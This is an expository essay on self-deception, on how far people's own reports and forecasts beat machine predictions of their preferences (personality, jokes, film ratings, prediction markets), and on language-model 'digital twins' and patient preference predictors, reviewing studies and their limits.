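
The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), argues that people can deceive themselves without intending to and without believing the truth at any level. Suppose Tom wants to be a moderate drinker, and this desire biases how he treats the evidence. He remembers the evenings when he stopped at two drinks. He reads an article about the benefits of red wine to the end, and he decides that a worrying blood test was probably a laboratory error. Mele would count Tom as self-deceived because this bias leads him to believe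 that he drinks moderately, although his evidence points the other way.

*The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), by the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars can give themselves away through nerves or the effort of keeping a story straight, and people who believe their own story avoid both problems. If Tom sincerely believes that he drinks moderately, he will be more convincing when his manager asks about his Monday absences. Von Hippel and Trivers also think that self-deceivers may retain the truth in a part of the mind that is less open to consciousness.

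Some evidence suggests that self-deception benefits people, at least for a while. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) cites studies in which overconfident people struck others as more capable and higher in status, but also one in which confident job applicants lost favor once it came out that they had overrated themselves. People who think too well of themselves tend to make a good first impression that wears off. This fits the idea that self-deception helps in brief encounters, but a present-day benefit doesn't show that self-deception evolved to provide it.

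The two theories could both be partly true, since Mele describes how self-deception works and von Hippel and Trivers explain why people are prone to it. But they suggest different places to look for it. If Mele is right, the best signs are in how Tom handles evidence, such as which articles he opens and which medical letters he leaves unread, and there may be no hidden knowledge to find. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, his account should become more flattering when he has someone to persuade, so an observer could compare what he tells his manager with what he tells his drinking friends. He might also sometimes act on the truth, as when he books a taxi home before he has had a drink.

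Under either theory, a self-deceived person shouldn't show the usual signs of lying. Mele's Tom isn't lying, and von Hippel and Trivers argue that the advantage of self-deception is that it removes those signs. Software designed to detect deceit in faces or voices would probably miss Tom's self-deception.

### How self-deception gets into the profile

Even an AI system with access to everything a person writes can adopt his false beliefs about himself. Suppose Tom wrongly believes that he drinks moderately. His diary describes Friday as a quiet drink with a friend, he tells his sister in a message that he has cut down, and he enters eight units a week in a health survey. A system that treats these as three independent pieces of evidence will become confident that he drinks moderately, when all three reflect the same false belief. Another year of diary entries would make the system more confident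 but no more accurate. Errors in the system's own assumptions about behaviour would add to the problem.

Questionnaires can mislead psychologists when people misjudge themselves. Tenney and colleagues describe research in which people who overrated themselves reported better relationships, but peers or observers rated those relationships as worse. Someone who exaggerates their abilities may also exaggerate how well they get on with people.

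Self-deception can also keep evidence from being collected. If Tom puts off his check-up, his medical record will contain no new blood test, and a system might take the missing test as a sign of good health.

Records that the person doesn't compose are a better check. Tenney and colleagues had 80 students carry a small recorder for four days, which captured 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes without the students knowing when. Coders listened for 17 kinds of behaviour, such as talking, laughing and watching television, and the researchers compared the results with the students' beliefs about their own behaviour. Students with more accurate beliefs had better relationships, according to their friends, parents and partners. For Tom, card payments and the times he gets home could provide a similar check. These records can correct his beliefs about what he does, but they don't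 show what he wants.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose an assistant that reads Ruth's messages and calendar estimates a 30% probability that she secretly wishes someone else would take over caring for her mother. It asks her, and she says no. How far should the assistant lower its estimate?

The answer depends on how often people deny such a wish when they have it and when they don't. Suppose that people without the wish deny it 98% of the time, and let *d* be the share of people with the wish who deny it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ruth has the wish after denying it is

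0.30 × *d* / (0.30 × *d* + 0.70 × 0.98).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in Ruth's position, 300 have the wish and 700 don't, and 686 of those 700 deny having it. If people with the wish deny it 90% of the time, 270 of the 956 denials are false, so Ruth's denial lowers the probability that she has the wish only from 30% to about 28%. If they deny it only 20% of the time, 60 of the 746 denials are false, and the probability falls to about 8%. How much the same answer lowers the probability therefore depends on the assumed rate of false denial.

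If the rate is 90%, a yes would still be strong evidence. Thirty people with the wish would admit to it, and 14 without it would say yes by mistake or for some other reason, so a yes would raise the probability of the wish to about 68%. A system that assumed this rate would therefore give weight to Ruth's answer mainly when she agreed with its hypothesis.

A denial is at most very weak evidence for the suspicion, though some people treat it as a sign that the suspicion is right. Even if everyone with the wish denied it, a denial would raise the probability only from 30% to 30.4%, because nearly everyone without the wish denies it too. Asking Ruth again would not help much either, since whatever made her say no the first time would probably make her say it again.

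A false denial need not be self-deception. Ruth might know what she wishes and prefer not to tell an app, much as Grassi's participants noticed the swaps and didn't mention them. The calculation would give the same result, but Ruth would know her own wish and the system would be guessing at it.

To find the right rate, researchers need people whose wish they can establish without relying on either the denial or the system's suspicion. That is possible for some behaviour. A saliva test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can show how many people who deny smoking have recently used nicotine. No such test exists for wishes, but other evidence could narrow the range:

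- Researchers could record people's answers now and follow them for years, to see how many later acknowledge a wish they had denied. This would miss anyone who never acknowledges it, and it would count some wishes that were new.
- They could compare answers given anonymously with answers given to a relative or an employer. The gap would show how much of the denial is concealment, but people who have deceived themselves would probably deny the wish in both.
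- They could see what people do when the opportunity comes, such as whether those who denied wanting help with a parent accept a free place in a care home. Some would accept for the parent's sake, so this needs interpretation too.

The company behind the assistant can't set the rate by counting how many of the people it suspects deny the wish, because that would assume its suspicions were correct, which the denials call into question. A rate measured for smoking wouldn't apply to feelings about a parent, and the 30% and the 98% need evidence too. If the 30% came partly from messages in which Ruth had already said she was happy to look after her mother, the system would also be counting the same denial twice. Without evidence to favor a rate of 20% over one of 90%, the system could justify only a probability somewhere between 8% and 28% after her answer.

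## Machine forecasts compared with the person's own

An assistant that doubts what a person says about their own wishes needs evidence that machines judge people better than people judge themselves. Two well-known studies from the 2010s do not provide this evidence, though they may seem to. Both compared a machine's judgments with those of friends, relatives or strangers, and used the judged person's own answers to measure accuracy.

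### Personality and jokes

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated volunteers' scores from their Facebook Likes, and some of their Facebook friends also judged their personalities. The model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.56 and the friends' judgements at 0.49. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. It could not have been more accurate than the volunteers themselves, because the study measured accuracy against their own answers.

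One of the paper's peer reviewers later criticised the way people had reported it. The criticism appears in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, on the website of Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests. The reviewer estimated that if someone rates themselves above average on a trait, a friend guesses this correctly 74.5% of the time and the model 78%. Both figures may be too high. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) converts a correlation of 0.35 into 61% correct guesses, and the same conversion would give friends about 66% and the model about 69%. The reviewer also pointed out that the friends and the model were picking up different things, since each still predicted a good deal of the questionnaire after allowing for the other.

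Later studies mostly found weaker predictions. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of research using Facebook data, puts the average correlation at 0.34, well below what friends achieved in 2015. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models since replaced by newer ones. Correlations between the models' combined ratings and the users' own ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because they had no training on users with known scores and the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. Values probably matter more to a person's interests than traits such as extraversion do, but *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*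 lists correlations of only 0.13 to 0.35 for moral and personal values inferred from people's use of apps and websites.

The second well-known study concerned humour, where people should have an advantage over a computer. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether recommender systems or people better predicted what would make someone laugh. The systems beat strangers, friends and relatives. Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in Valley News (2016). At a museum in Chicago, 61 pairs of visitors, mostly friends or relatives, rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm built on 454 people's ratings made the same predictions more accurately. The margin was small in another contest, between an algorithm and 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for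 over five years. *It's No Joke* reports that people picked the jokes their partner found funniest 57% of the time and the algorithm 61%.

The algorithm had only four ratings from each visitor, but it also had hundreds of other people's ratings of the same jokes. A husband has probably never learned that people who like one joke about boomerangs tend to like another about dentists. This shows that knowing someone well is a poor substitute for that kind of data. It doesn't show how well the visitors would have predicted their own reactions. Jokes are a bad way to test that, because a person has to hear a joke to know what it is.

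### Predicting one's own film ratings

Films are a better subject because people usually know something about a film before they see it. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts of their own film ratings with those of recommender systems. It used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films from half a star to five stars. A research lab at the University of Minnesota runs the site.

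From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a particular film. Those who hadn't could forecast their rating and say how sure they were. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts but made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these forecasts, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, and half of these ratings came more than 58 days after the forecast. The researchers left out ratings that came within a day. Most of those came within half an hour of the member answering "not seen", so the member had probably just remembered seeing the film.

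To explain what each side might know, Chen and colleagues treat a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between member and film + the noise of the occasion

Suppose Ruth joins MovieLens and watches a film about a restaurant kitchen. Its general appeal is worth 3.4 stars, and Ruth tends to rate films 0.2 stars higher than other people do. The film suits her taste, which adds 0.9, but she has a headache that evening, which takes off 0.5, so she gives it 4 stars.

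If thousands of people have rated the film and Ruth has rated hundreds of others, a recommender can estimate the first two parts precisely. It can estimate the match only as far as her past ratings reveal it, for example through high marks for similar films. Ruth has a rough idea of the film's general appeal from reviews. She also knows things about the match that she has never entered on the site, such as that the trailer didn't interest her or that her sister loved the film. Neither Ruth nor the recommender can predict the headache. If Hayek was right that people hold useful knowledge that never reaches a central office, Ruth's forecast should add information to the recommender's, especially for films with few ratings.

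The researchers compared members' forecasts with MovieLens's predictions and with those of three recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. They updated these three with all the ratings the member had given up to the moment of each forecast. Matrix factorisation describes each member and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The item-neighbourhood model uses the member's ratings of the most similar films. The stacked model combines all the machine forecasts with facts such as the film's age and genre. The last column of the table shows how often each forecaster correctly picked which of two films the same member would rate higher. Guessing would score 50%.

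| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

Members predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the machines. Their advantage remained after the researchers subtracted what the film's and the member's average ratings would predict, which leaves mainly the match and the noise. Members' forecasts correlated with that remainder at 0.63, compared with at most 0.47 for the machines. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, the correlations with the full rating were 0.65 for members and 0.41 for matrix factorisation. Both results are what we would expect from the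 equation if members know things about the match that their records don't contain.

A machine could still be worth consulting if it had information the member lacked, so the researchers also combined the two. Adding the member's forecast to all the machines' information cut the average squared error by 26%. Adding the machines' information to the member's forecast reduced the error much less, and that reduction could have been due to chance. A member's earlier forecasts about other films, even similar ones, did not measurably improve the prediction for a new film, so the platform could not ask a few times and then stop. Asking members how sure they were also added little, and the surest members were somewhat too optimistic.

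### Where the machines caught up

Recommenders are mostly used to rank items for one person, and the members' advantage at ranking was less certain. Members clearly ranked films better than MovieLens did, but their lead of five to eight points over the trained recommenders could have been due to chance. Only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. When at least 90 days passed between forecast and rating, the trained recommenders ranked films better than the members did, but this result is based on only 27 people. Members may have been especially good at predicting how high their ratings would be overall, which is less useful for choosing between two films.

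The machines also did well on old, popular films. In 238 cases, a member said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, and typically about four years earlier. The members' forecasts correlated with their forgotten ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorisation and 0.73 for the item-neighbourhood model. Compared with the main sample, these films had about twice as many ratings and the members had rated about four times as many films, so the machines had plenty of data on both. These cases also help rule out the possibility that members later gave a film whatever rating they had predicted, because the rating came first. But some members may have partly remembered the film, which would have helped their forecasts.

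The main result covers only films that members later rated, about 2% of the films they had forecast ratings for. Members rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. To correct for this imbalance, the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating, and the members' lead grew. The correction works only if, among otherwise similar cases, members were as likely to rate a film they disliked as one they enjoyed. Someone who expected to love a film but gave up after twenty minutes may never have rated it, and that failed forecast would be missing from the data.

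The test was harder for MovieLens than its score suggests, because most of the films came from the hundred it ranked highest for each member. Its predictions for these films were close together, which made it hard to separate good films from bad. On 60 films from a broader selection, its correlation rose to 0.54, compared with 0.84 for members. Its recommendations may also have helped the members. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), which reports an earlier experiment on the same site, found that recommendations change what people expect of films they haven't seen. However, members rarely copied the platform's predictions directly. Their forecasts matched them, to the nearest half star, only slightly more often than chance.

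The trained recommenders were standard. A large company could use newer kinds of model and records of what people searched for, paused and abandoned, so the members' lead might shrink. Those records would still lack part of what Ruth knows about a film unless she told someone. The speed-dating experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, in which another woman's rating was a better guide than a photograph and a profile, is compatible with this because the women had little information of their own, whereas film enthusiasts often know the director, the cast and their own history with both.

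### Predicting what people will do

Ruth is probably better at predicting whether she will like a video than whether she will stop watching at a quarter past eleven. Laboratory studies have found that people are too optimistic about carrying out their own plans, and that observers are less so. On that evidence, an outsider should be better than Ruth at predicting whether she will stop on time.

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. In these markets, users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The outcomes they asked about happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Bettors were too optimistic even in markets where the person never placed a bet.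 The person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events.

Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because the person controls the outcome. A student who has written nothing by Thursday night knows better than anyone else whether they will finish by Friday. The corrections also came late, so they don't show that people foresaw their failures when they set the goal. The other bettors had little information beyond the question, the person's comments and any earlier markets. Ruth's video app has a year-long record of her nights, the kind of record people tend to ignore when they make plans. The Manifold results are therefore a reason to distrust confident strangers, but not to distrust the app's forecast of Ruth's bedtime.

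Studies of language models have more often compared their forecasts with those of other people than with the person's own. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health programmes, found that language models predicted behaviour about as well as human raters did. But the raters were predicting other people's behaviour from descriptions of scenarios, and some said they needed to know more about the people described. A digital twin, a language model that has data about one person and answers as that person would, might have some of that information.

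### What counts as the right answer

The personality, joke and film studies all scored forecasts mainly against something the person had reported, so a machine can score better by repeating the person's mistakes. Suppose that Tom, before he decided to stop drinking, rated his self-control highly on a personality questionnaire. If one model inferred from his card payments that he had very little self-control and another reproduced his flattering answers, the second would score better. The language models in the study by Marengo and colleagues rated users as less agreeable and less conscientious than the users rated themselves. The researchers describe this as underestimation, which is correct if the questionnaire is the standard. But some users may have thought too well of themselves, and comparing the models' ratings with the users' own cannot show which explanation is right.

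Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the Likes model predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health, and for some of these it did better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. This is better evidence for the popular claim, because the questionnaire was not the standard of accuracy here and the model could outperform it. But the questionnaire measured personality, and the volunteers were not asked to forecast these outcomes themselves. Someone who wants to know how much Tom drinks would ask him about drinking before asking whether he is the life of the party, so a fair test would compare the model with his answer about drinking.

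The film study is a fairer test of self-knowledge, because a person's forecast can turn out to be wrong. But the forecast is checked against the same person's later rating, and people don't rate films with perfect consistency. When members rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart, they gave exactly the same rating 49% of the time. A rating also leaves out much of what matters on any account of well-being. If Ruth correctly forecasts that she will give a kitchen film four stars, her accuracy doesn't reflect the sleep she loses by watching it until one in the morning.

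The reverse can happen too. Ruth might give two stars to a slow documentary about people caring for their parents, then find a month later that it had helped her talk to her mother about the hospital. If she and MovieLens had both predicted her rating perfectly, she would have been less likely to see the film, because MovieLens would have had good reason to rank it low and she would have had good reason to skip it.

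## Language models that answer for a particular person

Ruth's video app predicts what she will watch, and MovieLens predicts how she will rate a film. A digital twin answers as the person would, so it can take almost any question. Someone with a twin of Ruth could ask it whether she supports a new tax, how much she trusts her neighbours, or whether she would want doctors to resuscitate her. Companies already sell simulated respondents to market researchers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that one of them, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. Some bioethicists would like to use twins to work out what a patient who can no longer speak would have wanted.

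### How researchers build and score a twin

Researchers make most twins without specially training a model. They ask someone a long list of questions, put the answers into a language model's prompt, and tell the model to answer further questions as that person. Twin-2K-500, a public collection of such answers, comes from 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer instead talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

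Sometimes a transcript already contains the answer, as when someone tells the interviewer that they are too disabled to work and a later question is whether they have a job. In other cases the model has to infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work, because full-time students are unlikely to have jobs.

Researchers score a twin by asking it and the person the same new questions and comparing their answers. Some researchers count exact matches, while others measure how close the answers are. Under the second method, if Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

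When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions two weeks later, participants repeated 79.5% of their earlier answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this kind of consistency rate to get its normalised accuracy, since it seems unfair to expect a twin to match a person's answers more often than the person does. In the first version of the study, from 2024, the interview-based twins had a normalised accuracy of about 0.85.

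A normalised accuracy of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about a participant could score about 0.75 by always giving the most common answer. On the 150 questions in the latest version of the study, those answers would be right 59.3% of the time before normalisation.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Ruth supports a new tax but, through carelessness or a passing mood, gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A twin that always answers that she supports the tax will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). The twin is more consistent than Ruth, but it has no information about her view of the tax that she lacks.

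### What the personal information adds

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how much this personal information helps. They designed 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation and buying luxury goods, and registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance. The participants were 1,784 of the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500, and each person's twin then answered the same questions. The table compares these twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy means how close the twins' answers were to the people's answers, and the correlation is between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question.

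| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None: a language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers do fairly well because a guess on a short scale is seldom as wrong as it could be. If Ruth answers 4 out of 7, a random guess will be less than two steps away on average. A model with no information about Ruth achieves most of the improvement over random guessing by predicting how people tend to answer. Giving it her age, education, politics and so on adds 0.012. Several hundred of her other answers add only 0.002 more, which could be due to chance.

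The personal information improved the correlation more than the accuracy. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. At 0.20, it is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise while accuracy barely changes. Suppose Ruth rates her sense of having no control over things at 2 out of 7, and Tom rates his at 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is one point off. If Ruth's twin answers 3 and Tom's answers 5, each is still one point off, but the twins now rank Ruth and Tom correctly. On a question like this one, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

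Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins with a simple baseline that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers. The baseline was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of people's own retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. A normalised accuracy of nearly 0.9 is therefore possible without any information about the individual.

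The same researchers worked out which differences between people the twins missed. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 out of 100, and Ruth answers 80 both now and a month later. Her 20 points above the average are a lasting difference, not noise. If she tends to answer every question about 5 points higher than other people do, the other 15 points are specific to this question. Among the Twin-2K-500 participants, noise accounted for 39% of the variation around the average answers, people's general tendency to answer high or low for 6%, and lasting differences specific to the question for the remaining 55%. The twins captured about a tenth of these question-specific differences. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never saw, captured 58% of them.

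So people differ mainly in what they think about particular things, and these twins mostly failed to capture those differences. They did better when their information was closely related to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, they captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation in this way, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

The fault lies partly with the data and partly with the language model. In Twin-2K-500, an ordinary statistical model, given the same records and other participants' answers to the question, explained 15% of the variation around the average. The twins explained 5%, so they missed information that was in the records. But 61% of the variation was stable, and the statistical model fell far short of that too. Answers to 500 standard survey questions apparently leave out a lot about a person.

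### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the twins' mistakes. The first is that the twins' answers varied too little. They were less spread out than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were typically closer to the answers of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins also relied on stereotypes, since a twin given over 500 answers responded much as a twin given only the 14 demographic facts did. Pew Research Center similarly reports that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

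The twins also answered more accurately for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views than for others.

The other two distortions probably come from the underlying model. First, the twins' answers differed from those of their human counterparts in consistent directions. The twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted. Second, the twins were too rational. They tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong, and they didn't show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. They reproduced the tendency to stick with a default in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment on the same bias.

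Excessive rationality matters most for anyone who hopes a twin will know a person's interests. A twin of Tom that reasons well about alcohol might give him good advice, and Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. But such a twin would be a poor guide to what Tom himself would say or do. If a company presented the twin's advice as Tom's own opinion, it would misrepresent him, even if the advice was sensible.

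### Why the interview-based twins did better

Much of the gap between Park and colleagues' normalised accuracy of 0.85 and Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20 arises because only Park and colleagues divided by people's consistency. The two groups also calculated correlations differently. For personality, Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with their twin's five scores. In the latest version of the paper, this correlation averaged 0.83 for the interview-based twins. But it was 0.73 for twins that were given only a few demographic facts, presumably because many people's profiles have a similar shape. When the researchers instead compared different people on the same trait, which is closer to what Peng and colleagues did, the interview-based twins' correlation was 0.56.

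That is still well above 0.20. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the questions were easier. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, which are what people talk about when an interviewer asks for the story of their lives. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. They had already removed 27 questions that the interviewer asked almost word for word. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, mostly asked people to react to things they had never seen before.

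The interview-based twins also did badly when the task was less familiar. Participants played five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of ten dollars to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount sent will triple. People sent 68% of their money on average, while twins given both interviews and survey answers sent 52%. Across the five games, these twins predicted individual choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone would have. Although people had told the interviewer a good deal about their values, the correlation between their choices and those of their interview-based twins was only 0.11 when different people were compared within the same game.

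A German study supports the same conclusion. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a household survey that had not been designed for the purpose, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation between people and their twins was 0.59. The survey covers matters such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer often follows from another. Social media posts seem to be less useful than survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and several open models people's posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and the models often placed people with extreme scores near the middle. An assistant that remembers its user's old conversations has richer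 material than these posts, but much of it would also be unrelated to the question at hand.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have helped with some questions and not others. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better than the older GPT-4.1 they had used for their main results. In 2026, Park and colleagues reran their twins with Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than all of these models. Given both interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, up from 68.3% with GPT-4o, which raised normalised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.92. GPT-4o had closed just under half of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people as well as they match their own answers, and Opus 5.5 closed two thirds of it.

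Some of the distortions shrank as well. Twins given both kinds of information agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model told nothing about the person 64% of the time, so they were closer to the person than to the generic model, unlike the twins in Peng's study. They also agreed with the person more often than with a twin based on demographics alone. Their answers were still too uniform, and the extra information did not make them less calculating in the money games. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile after designing the study and collecting the data, so they have an interest in good results, though they report these failures in detail.

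Training a model further on human answers gives mixed results. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% by training a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. Ahn and colleagues found that training didn't carry over well to new questions. In the 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 answers produced twins whose answers varied more realistically, about as much as people's do, but it captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person.

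Like the personality studies, these tests treat the person's own answer as correct, so they cannot show that a twin knows Ruth's interests better than she does. As long as she can answer for herself, the twin's main advantage is that it is easier to ask.

### Patients who cannot answer

Suppose that Ruth's mother has a stroke and cannot tell the doctors whether she wants to be on a ventilator. If she left no instructions, the doctors will probably ask Ruth what her mother would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. A digital twin of the mother should therefore be compared with Ruth, whose guesses are easier to improve on than her mother's own answers would have been.

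In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, attribute such failures to stress, lack of time, misunderstanding of the patient's values and surrogates' tendency to project their own. Ruth might choose the ventilator because she cannot bear to lose her mother, and believe that her mother would have chosen it too.

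A machine that matched patients' choices more than 68% of the time would beat the average surrogate, but it wouldn't need much information about the patient to do so. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that predicting the most common preference was about as accurate as asking the patient's chosen surrogate. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues similarly note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier work suggested language models such as GPT-4 could predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but left it unclear whether they could predict the choices of individuals who differ from the average.

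Research on individual patients has just begun. In 2025, Starke and colleagues published a proof of concept in *NEJM AI* for using machine learning to predict patients' preferences.

The most informative test of such a predictor would compare its accuracy with the surrogate's and with that of always guessing the most common answer to each question. The second comparison would show how much of the predictor's accuracy depended on knowing the patient. Researchers should also ask patients the same questions twice, as Park and colleagues did, because patients who change their answers within two weeks limit how accurate any prediction could be.

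The distortions that Peng and colleagues found would matter more in a hospital than in a marketing survey. Their twins were worst at telling people apart on questions where some answers sound better than others, and seemed biased toward the better-sounding ones. Questions about dying are often like that. If Ruth's mother wanted every possible treatment but thought it selfish to say so, her twin might well answer that she would refuse a ventilator.

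### The dispute over predicting patients' wishes

Bioethicists first proposed a patient preference predictor that would use the known preferences of people similar to the patient in age, sex and so on. Critics objected that even if its predictions were accurate, they would rest on the wrong kind of data, because knowing what most women of 74 want doesn't show what Ruth's mother values, or why. In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, a personalised version that uses a language model adapted to material from the patient's own life. They argue that if doctors and relatives aim to choose as the patient would have chosen, a more accurate guide based on her own values would help them respect the autonomy she used to have.

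The survey evidence complicates this reply, because a model given personal data may not base its answer on them. The twins in Peng's study had hundreds of personal answers in their prompts and still responded largely as their demographics suggested. A P4 could have the same fault as the older predictor while looking more personal. Its designers could check for this by giving it only the patient's demographic facts and seeing how often its answer changed.

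Critics of the personalised version include Annoni and Marchegiani. Annoni doubts that any prediction, however accurate, can respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide. Autonomy involves making a choice, not just getting the treatment one would have chosen. If Ruth's mother had been conscious and the doctors had correctly guessed her wishes without asking, they would still have wronged her.

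One reply to Annoni is that the argument applies equally to Ruth. If a machine's correct guess cannot respect her mother's autonomy, neither can Ruth's, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Another reply is that people's wishes still count after they lose the capacity to express them, which is why doctors follow written instructions and courts enforce wills. This reply is weaker because the P4, unlike a will, would often supply a decision that the patient never made. Annoni accepts that a predictor might be justified on other grounds, such as honouring the patient's identity or relieving relatives of some of the burden.

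Ruth's mother may also never have made up her mind about ventilators, which would leave the twin nothing to predict. If Chang is right about hard choices, no amount of data would reveal what she would have committed herself to. A twin told to choose would still give an answer, but designers could have it give a probability instead. In the study by Park and colleagues, the twins' probabilities were well calibrated for survey questions, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. If the probability were near 50%, the doctors would know not to rely on the prediction, but they wouldn't know whether Ruth's mother had been undecided or the twin didn't model her well enough.

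People also disagree about whether a prediction should replace Ruth's decision or inform it. Her mother may have valued having her daughter decide more than she valued accuracy, and she would lose that if the prediction replaced Ruth. If Ruth received it as evidence, she could weigh it against information the twin lacked, such as what her mother said when a neighbour was dying. But she might find it hard to overrule a machine with a reputation for accuracy, and whether she should is part of the general question of when to defer to such systems.

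Some of these difficulties would disappear if doctors asked patients in advance. While she was well, Ruth's mother could say whether she wanted a predictor, read its answers, and correct the wrong ones. But doctors could use the same conversation to ask her about ventilators. In the surveys that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a person's earlier answer to the same question captured nearly six times as much of what was specific to them as a twin's inference from everything else they had said.

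## Why perfect prediction of behaviour does not reveal what a person wants

Suppose today's digital twins were perfected, so that Tom's twin predicted everything he would say and do in any situation. An assistant that consulted the twin would still have to work out what Tom wants. Since he stopped drinking, he has eaten a large bag of crisps at nine every night. The twin predicts that he will do so again tonight, but that does not settle whether the assistant should put crisps in his weekly shopping.

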